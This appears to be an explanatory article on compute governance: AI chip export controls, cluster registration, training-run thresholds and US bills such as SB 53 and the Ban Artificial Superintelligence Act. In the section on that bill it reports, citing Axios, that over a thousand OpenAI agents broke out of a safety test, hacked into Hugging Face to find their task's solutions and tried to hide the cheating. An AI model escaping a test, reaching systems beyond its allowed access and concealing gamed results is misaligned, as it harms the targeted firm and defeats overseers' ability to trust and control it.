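# Government licensing of AI chips and computing power

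## What is being licensed, and why computing hardware?

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. The most capable AI models need thousands of specialised processors. A government can require a licence, or at least registration, from anyone who wants to buy, export, own, rent or use those processors in large numbers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers have proposed going further, with registers of chips and permits for the largest training runs. Researchers call these measures compute governance, "compute" being short for computing power.

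Licensing chips is an indirect way to address worries about what AI models might do, since models are software and an unused chip is harmless. The case for it rests on the claim that hardware is the input to AI that a state can most easily see, count and withhold.

### Chips, operations and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the trillions of multiplications and additions that AI requires, many of them at once. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from a research group that tracks AI hardware. To train a leading model, developers network thousands of chips into a cluster, with links fast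 enough for all of them to work on one task.

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Rules about models usually set a threshold in total FLOP, while rules about chips and clusters set one in FLOP/s.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies that ratio by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on specification sheets, and real performance can differ. US export rules instead use total processing performance, which is a chip's speed weighted by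 the bit length of its operations.

To train a model, the cluster processes a huge amount of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to compute an answer from an input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips to run. But a popular product answers millions of people all day, so inference uses a lot of hardware in total. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The final training run that a permit would cover is therefore probably a minority of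 a leading company's chip use.

How big is a big run? Take 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act places additional duties on a model. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, counted three or four models above it in March 2024. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips zeros. For ordinary arithmetic Nvidia (2024) halves it, which leaves about 10¹⁵ a second. Chips in a large cluster also spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the group's method for such sums, gives 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed as the typical utilisation. At 40 per cent, one H100 performs

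10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day,

and 10²⁵ divided by that is about 290,000 chip-days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish in 29 days. A university department with 64 of them would need more than twelve years. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and if that whole fleet could work on a single run it would finish in about four hours.

The estimate is about 386,000 chip-days at 30 per cent utilisation and 231,000 at 50 per cent. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast, roughly halves the chip-days needed for the same number of FLOP.

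### Four instruments

Suppose an American company sells 10,000 H100 chips to a cloud firm abroad, which rents them for a month to a start-up that trains a model. Governments could step in at four points, and in public debate people often call all of them "licensing" without distinguishing between them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to sell or export | The seller or exporter | Before the chips change hands or leave the country |
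| Registration of ownership | Whoever holds the chips | On acquisition, and again at each transfer |
| Permit for a training run | The developer | Before training starts |
| Duty on cloud providers | The firm that rents out the chips | When a customer signs up, or when its use passes a set size |

Where a government requires export licences or training permits, a sale or training run may not go ahead without its permission. A register requires only information, as does the usual duty on cloud providers, a know-your-customer rule that makes them verify who is renting. A government could also order providers to refuse certain customers.

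US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and the government has since repealed, imposed reporting duties without requiring anyone to get a permit. As Sastry and colleagues describe it, developers had to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Cloud providers had to report when a foreign customer rented enough compute for a training run above the 10²⁶ threshold. The European threshold also triggers duties without making training conditional on approval.

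Each instrument also leaves someone out. An export licence applies to the sale, and the exporting government has much less control over a chip once a foreign buyer has installed it. The start-up in the example neither exports nor owns anything, so an export licence and an ownership register would both miss it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, so a register of owners would mostly list the companies they rent from. The cloud duty began partly as a way to close the same gap in the 2022 export controls, because a company that could not import a chip could still rent one over the internet. A training permit applies to the computation, so it covers both owners and renters, but the government has to know that a run is about to start.

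### The argument for governing hardware

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, set out the case at length. They start from how much compute matters. The compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months, and models improve at their training task in a predictable way as compute increases. If so, anyone who wants a leading model must get hold of a great many chips. (More efficient training methods weaken this premise over time, as the authors acknowledge.)

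Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and storage, and the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and need permits and grid connections. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. The largest sites have since become more conspicuous. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Inspectors can use these signs to find buildings, though some data centres are underground or inside other industrial sites. Most data centres also host work unrelated to AI, and a government needs records from the operator to learn which models a known facility trains.

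Chips are also excludable, meaning that their holder can keep other people from using them. A developer must either possess chips or rent them from someone who can cut off access, and while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. By contrast, once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. But the power to exclude belongs to whoever holds the chip. A government has that power only through companies it can compel, and it loses it over chips sent to an uncooperative country once they are delivered.

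The quantity of hardware is the simplest thing to measure. An official can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking, but there is no comparable unit for a research team's talent. Counting hardware gives an upper limit on what its owner could train in a given time. Working out what the owner did train also requires knowing the utilisation and number formats, as the spread in the chip-day figures above suggests.

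The last property is that very few firms can make the chips, so a government does not have to police millions of sellers. Sastry and colleagues conclude from these four properties that a state could see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules.

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why regulating AI where people use it, as governments do with most products, would not be enough for the gravest risks. First, a finished model runs on comparatively little hardware, and its weights are a file that its owner can publish or a thief can steal, so regulators could not find every copy. Second, a model need not be widely used to do grave harm. A single deployment could help someone design a pathogen, even if the developer never released the model outside the company. During training, a dangerous model is still in one large, visible place.

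The argument is narrower than its critics sometimes suppose. The paper prescribes no particular policy, and its authors differ on which ones would be desirable. They want to exclude small-scale computing. Heim and colleagues, three of the same authors, would reserve advance controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, and they concede that "some things are better ungoverned." BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, compares computing hardware to americium, a radioactive element that is strictly licensed in bulk but also used in household smoke detectors. The comparison holds as long as dangerous models require large amounts of computing power.

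### Who makes the chips

Design is the first step in production and takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provided more than 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, with Google's second. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90 per cent in 2024, but that category excludes Google's TPUs, so the two figures do not show a decline.

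Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all leading AI chips. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, estimates that TSMC had 73 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026. That market includes older and simpler chips, and TSMC's share of leading AI chips is higher. To make them, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes these machines.

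The most expensive component of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory in the same package as the processor. Three firms supply nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix's share at 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33 and Micron's at 18 (the figures are rounded). SK Hynix had 64 per cent a year earlier, so shares shift quickly among the same three firms.

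Epoch AI calculates that five buyers at the far end of the chain, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

A rule that binds TSMC, ASML or the memory makers therefore reaches almost every advanced AI chip in the world. Only Micron among these firms is American, so much of Washington's leverage depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. China's Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under US controls, has its chips made through a separate supply chain and accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Export licensing also doesn't cover hardware that stays in the country, so a government would need one of the other three instruments to control it. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its hardware research, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the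 United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

### Where the dispute lies

The main doubts about licensing are whether governments can track chips and prevent evasion, and how much the rules would burden people they do not target. Owners can resell chips or rent them out across a border, and a government that has found a data centre still does not know what runs inside it. Smugglers already move large numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading developers it tracks add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025, out of around 16 million it estimates were in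 operation worldwide. Most AI chips were therefore used for something other than frontier development, and a rule that covered every chip would impose its paperwork, delays and loss of privacy largely on people it was not meant for.

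## What licensing and registration schemes have been proposed?

Proposed licensing schemes usually include a threshold meant to exempt ordinary users of AI chips. The thresholds discussed here range from 16 chips to about 100,000. Above the threshold, some schemes would require a report, others a permit, and the strictest would forbid the largest training runs. Few would license the hardware itself. Most would regulate models, and use chips and data centres to find out who is building them.

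### Reporting large runs and clusters

Executive Order 14110 is the only American scheme covering hardware inside the country that ever took effect. It required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also licenses chip exports, proposed a rule to turn these reporting duties into a standing regulation. Its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, explains that cluster reports had to include each cluster's location and total computing power.

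The order targeted what it called dual-use foundation models. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Compute is a convenient stand-in for this definition because officials can't tell from outside whether a model meets it, while developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start.

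At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so it reaches the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for training runs in 29 days. An owner with half that capacity did not have to report it, yet a developer using it could finish a reportable run in about two months. The government would then have relied on only the developer to report the run.

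Executive Order 14110 set no penalty for failing to report, and its reporting duties lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when the Bureau's rule was still a proposal. The revocation is in Executive Order 14148, though some accounts credit Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) reproduces the list of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda revoked by Executive Order 14148, including 14110, and a letter in which Trump reports the revocation to the Speaker of the House. Because any president can revoke an executive order, a lasting register would need a statute.

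### Laws that regulate models and leave hardware alone

The statutes that legislators have passed apply to models. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must test it adversarially, by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents. The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* notes that the EU's AI Office can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute. Buying, owning or renting chips triggers none of these duties. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, which is 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s passes the European threshold in a month but needs more than nine months to reach the American one.

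California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the 10²⁶ figure. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report safety incidents. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*. The law also has a revenue threshold, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, so a developer's duties do not depend on compute alone.

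California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Newsom then convened a working group, and legislators wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. The new bill left out the duties on compute providers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis called its approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047.

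New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies only to developers. It differs from California's law mainly in its shorter deadline for disclosing incidents. Developers must do so within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has enacted a similar law.

Members of Congress have mostly followed the states. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and adds fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, does include a licence, but for auditors. A federal under secretary would license independent verification organisations, and every very large developer would have to retain one, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section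 by Section* (2026). An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the government for a possible emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 also concerns models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models, on criteria it had not specified. American developers may therefore need the government's permission in practice to release a model, though no statute requires that permission or sets out how to get it. People who buy chips for use at home face no comparable restriction.

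Those of these laws that rely on a fixed number of FLOP share a weakness. Nobody has shown that dangerous abilities appear at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and the figures mainly identify very large training runs. The EU's power of designation is one remedy. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act instead defines a frontier model by its performance on dangerous tasks, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. That suits the bill's purpose of giving the government access to models for testing, without any power to block their release. It would work less well for a permit to train, because developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Intervening before training requires a measure that is available in advance, and compute is the obvious candidate.

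### Permits with hardware monitoring

Some stricter proposals combine oversight of AI models with oversight of hardware. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) defines "AI Oversight" as a comprehensive regime for the United States and lists tracking and licensing hardware as its first element. The rationale is national security, specifically the possibility that frontier models will soon help terrorists or hostile states acquire biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Drafters who share this concern have disagreed considerably about how much control of hardware it justifies.

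#### The Romney bill

In December 2024 Republican Senator Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill kept the two thresholds from Executive Order 14110, 10²⁶ FLOP for a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for a data centre. It would also create a dedicated regulator in the Commerce Department, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, and authorise $50 million for it.

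Owners of data centres above the threshold would have had to report their names and the data centres' locations. The threshold refers to "integer or floating-point operations" but does not specify a number format. A site would need about 100,000 H100s to reach it in 16-bit arithmetic but only 50,000 in 8-bit, so it is unclear whether the law would have applied to a site with 70,000.

The bill also covered the sale of chips. The senators used existing entries from the export-control list to define the products covered. Entries 3A090 and 4A090 cover advanced AI chips and computers containing them, while 3A001 and 4A003 are older and broader. Sellers of these products, and cloud providers, would have had to follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign persons. They would have collected the customer's name, its ultimate owners, the place where the product would be used and any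 internet address. They would also have reported transactions that might threaten national security.

The bill would not have required any buyer to hold a licence. Domestic buyers would also have skipped the identity check, because the bill treats anyone in the United States as a US person, whatever their nationality. A smuggler could therefore have avoided the bill's customer checks by buying through a company in the United States, although exporting the chips afterwards would still have broken export law.

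A developer could train a covered model without the Office's permission, provided it followed the Office's standards for testing and cybersecurity. Before release, it had to evaluate the model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and notify the Office. The Office could then take up to 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its deployment. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and other breaches carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

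The bill defined "deploying" a model as giving access to it outside the developer's custody, so a company that used a model only internally would not have triggered the review. Sastry and colleagues, however, had argued that a model could do grave harm without leaving the company. To limit the burden, the senators confined the evaluation to those five risks and wrote that new requirements should not bar new entrants. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

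#### The Center for AI Policy's model acts

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted complete bills for members of Congress to borrow from. Its Responsible AI Act of 2025 (Center for AI Policy, 2025) would require developers of the largest general-purpose systems to obtain a deployment permit. An independent auditor would first have to certify that the developer had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit. AI data centres would have to meet minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks, and the bill provides for hardware monitoring. The administrator could update the technical definitions, including those of a "high-performance AI chip" and a "major AI hardware cluster".

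This version exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as makers of narrow AI with limited uses. At the H100's launch price, $1 billion buys about 29,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute threshold in SB 53, in around fourteen weeks and would still be usable afterwards. The spending exemption could therefore cover some developers whose models pass that threshold.

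A year earlier, the Center had asked for much more in its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The proposal corresponds to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had spoken to over 45 government offices, non-profits and AI companies. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, argued for the act in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wrote that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with catastrophic risk and that the government has to be able to intervene quickly in an emergency.

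This is the only scheme in this section that would have required a permit for hardware as such. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the text clause by clause in *RTFB*. Its first threshold was a final training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would complete in about a month. A developer at that threshold would have had to register its training plan in advance, stating who would train the model, the maximum compute and the location, including any cloud service. It would then have had to test the model every month and stop training if the model scored 80 per cent on any specified benchmark.

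A model that reached that score would count as "high-concern", and its developer would need four separate permits, covering the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. The hardware permit would apply to a specific collection of machines, and an owner who wanted to change or expand it substantially would have to apply again. Officials would judge the application on the owner's plans for verifying and controlling customers, for cybersecurity and for preventing physical theft. Three judges, assigned at random, would have 60 days to decide.

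The trouble this caused would depend largely on the meaning of "substantially". Data-centre operators install chips in batches, and the largest sites have been growing fast. If each batch counted as a substantial change, an operator could have applications pending almost all year. The act did provide a form of under two pages for low-risk uses such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. A separate section ordered the tracking of "high performance" AI hardware, which would have affected more than just permit holders, and Mowshowitz wanted the drafters to define the term.

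Knowingly training a model after being refused a permit would have been a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would have been a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. As Mowshowitz points out, this difference would have given a developer who expected a refusal a reason not to apply. The president could also have declared an AI emergency for up to a year and suspended permits, restricted access to hardware, seized model weights or halted frontier development.

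Mowshowitz supported monitoring hardware and requiring permits for dangerous models, but thought the 10²⁴ threshold was too low. He was also uneasy about how much discretion the draft gave the new agency, which could weigh an applicant's reputation and set most of the criteria for approval. A company might buy its hardware and train its model without knowing what it would need to get the final permit. The agency could use that discretion to reject a reckless developer that had met every written requirement, but it could also reject a careful one that was unpopular. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole scheme an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint". Jules Robins largely welcomed the draft but worried that developers might learn to train frontier models without a stock of specialised chips. Neither model act became law.

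### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

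The ban depends on what a system can do, and the sponsors' summary gives no FLOP threshold. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AI that only matches human performance is usually called artificial general intelligence, so the ban is wider than its name suggests. The ban would also cover systems that could easily be modified to reach that level. Casar added that the bill bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.

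Sanders and Casar argue that companies should not be free to build systems they may be unable to control. Sanders cited an attack on the AI firm Hugging Face when he announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand of OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety test and hacked into Hugging Face to find the solutions to their assigned task. They also tried to hide their cheating. If that counts as deceiving humans, the precursor ban would apply to existing systems.

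The sponsors' summary contains no duty for hardware owners to register chips, report a cluster or check customers. Hardware comes up only under foreign policy, where export controls are one means of preventing superintelligence abroad. The summary is too short to show what every clause of the bill requires, and the department's power to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" might let it demand records from data centres.

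A training permit scheme would probably need other measures to catch a company that trains a model without submitting a plan. A ban on a type of model has the same problem, and a register of large clusters would help to enforce either one.

Sanders had already proposed restricting hardware directly. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that extends the moratorium to upgrades. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the bill would also control exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect people from AI. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing capacity, but existing data centres could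 still be used to train any model.

Sanders and Casar's bill had no number when they unveiled it on 23 September. It would direct the new department to work with the State Department towards an international ban, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. Some opponents, including people in the technology industry, reject a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

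### An international cap on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty creating a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned against building superintelligence. Coalition members would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Because the two governments do not trust each other, the coalition would track chips and verify what their owners use them for.

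The cap is a tenth of the European threshold, which three or four models had already passed by March 2024. It would therefore stop developers from training new models at a scale that was ordinary for the leading companies more than two years ago. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing applications.

Why register clusters as small as 16 chips? The reason becomes clear from how long an unregistered cluster would need to reach the cap. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation perform

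16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second,

and 10²⁴ divided by that is about 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or 1,800 days. The owner would have to run the machines without a break for about five years. At 50 per cent utilisation it would take four years, and at 30 per cent more than six and a half. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve these times.

Executive Order 14110 left a much smaller margin. A cluster just below its reporting threshold could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so the government would have had little time to notice an unreported training run. For a five-year margin at 10²⁶ FLOP, a government would have to register clusters of about 1,600 H100s, far fewer than the order's 100,000. The figure of 16 H100s is lower still because it combines a wide margin with a low cap.

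A drawback is that registration would cover relatively small owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $544,000 at their launch price, and the university department with 64 chips in the earlier example would have to register. The margin also disappears if owners can pool their machines. Sixty clusters of 16 chips could together reach the cap in a month if they worked as efficiently as one large cluster, which is hard over ordinary internet connections. A verifier would have to look for pooling as well as for large buildings.

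In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement was technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence, but that better AI or new ways of developing it could weaken the agreement. They also acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist. No government has adopted the plan.

### The schemes compared

The table runs roughly from the lightest scheme to the strictest.

| Scheme | Trigger | Government permission | Duty on those who sell or hold chips | Status |
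|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Run above 10²⁶ FLOP; cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second | None needed | Report large clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the AI Office | None needed | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a revenue test | None needed | None | In force since January 2026 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP; data centre above 10²⁰ operations a second; listed chips | Office may prohibit deployment | Owners report large sites; sellers and cloud providers check foreign customers | Lapsed January 2025 |
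| Responsible AI Act (2025) | Training spending of at least $1 billion | Permit to deploy | Security and customer checks at AI data centres | Model text, never law |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (2024) | Registration from 10²⁴ FLOP; permits for high-concern models | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | Permit for each collection of hardware; tracking of high-performance chips | Model text, never law |
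| Data Center Moratorium Act (2026) | Building or upgrading an AI data centre | Not available during the moratorium | Stop new construction and upgrades | Introduced March 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Capabilities of the system | Plans before development, approval before release; superintelligence banned | None in the sponsors' summary | Unveiled September 2026 |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty (2025) | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents; run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Not available above the cap | Register clusters and accept verification | Proposal |

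## How does the chip licensing that already exists work?

The United States already licenses exports of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its Export Administration Regulations set out which products need a licence, and for which countries, buyers and uses. Export licensing is based on the chip, whereas most of the domestic schemes are based on the size of a model or a training run. Until November 2026, BIS had little say over who rented time on a chip once an exporter had lawfully delivered it.

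### How an exporter finds out whether it needs a licence

An American server maker with an order for 1,000 H100s from a cloud firm in Malaysia must first establish whether US export law applies to the goods. For advanced AI chips, it nearly always does. The regulations cover products leaving the United States, American products already abroad and, under the foreign direct product rule, foreign-made products that depend on American technology. A chip can therefore need a US licence even if TSMC makes it in Taiwan and ships it directly to a buyer in Singapore.

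The exporter then classifies the product under a code on the Commerce Control List. The main codes here are 3A090 and 4A090, which the Romney bill borrowed. Some products that perform just as well belong under other codes, so in October 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries to identify them, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

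After finding the code, the exporter looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups and applies the strictest rules to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China and lists Macau separately.

The exporter also has to screen the buyer against the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for goods others can buy freely, and find out where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. For AI chips, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany gets the same treatment as its parent. The intended use matters too, so a chip too slow for 3A090 can still need a licence if the exporter knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

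Some exports that require a licence can go ahead without an application, because the regulations contain licence exceptions, which authorise a category of exports in advance. In April 2024, for example, BIS split an exception for certain advanced computing products into two parts. Exporters must notify BIS to use only one of them, according to a press release carried by Publicnow (2024). If no exception applies, the exporter submits an application online, and BIS decides together with other government departments.

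The regulations also tell officials how to judge an application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them an unusually good reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", they consider the application without that presumption. The same licence requirement can therefore be close to a ban or only cause delay, and BIS can switch between the two review policies without changing which chips are on the list.

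The server maker in the example needs a licence because BIS made Malaysia a controlled destination in November 2026. It would not have needed one in 2024, and it would not need one now if the Malaysian firm belonged to an American company.

### Which chips are on the list

BIS grades chips by total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second) × (bit length of the operation).

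A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations on their data sheets. TPP is therefore the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length. That speed is the theoretical peak, not counting any speedup from sparsity.

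For the H100 that is 989.5 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast but the bit length is halved, so the score is the same. Weighting by bit length avoids the ambiguity in the Romney bill. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

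The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic circuits, counting only those made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. Entry 3A090 combines the two measures:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
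| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The rules measure density as well as TPP because a limit on TPP alone would let a manufacturer split a powerful chip into smaller ones and sell the buyer more of them. A chip with the H100's density and a quarter of its area would have a TPP of about 3,960, under the 4,800 limit, but its density would still put it in 3A090.a. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. This exemption covers most gaming hardware.

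Manufacturers can still design chips to fall just below the thresholds. Nvidia's H20, which it made for China, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly misses both parts of 3A090.b. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, so a chip below the published thresholds may still come under control.

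### From 2022 to the H200 sales

The first rule, issued in October 2022, required licences to export certain advanced chips and the computers containing them to China, and for goods going into Chinese supercomputers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the rule by pointing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology supports the armed forces. The only chips it covered were those that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections, and sold those in China.

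In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted the thresholds in the table, which put both chips back under control. The National Law Review noted that the new rule kept the licence requirement for all of China. The rule also extended the requirement to other countries because BIS feared that chips might be passed on from them.

The Biden administration then tried to license exports to nearly the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in January 2025 and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries remained almost completely shut out. Every other country received a quota, in most cases 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS also placed controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

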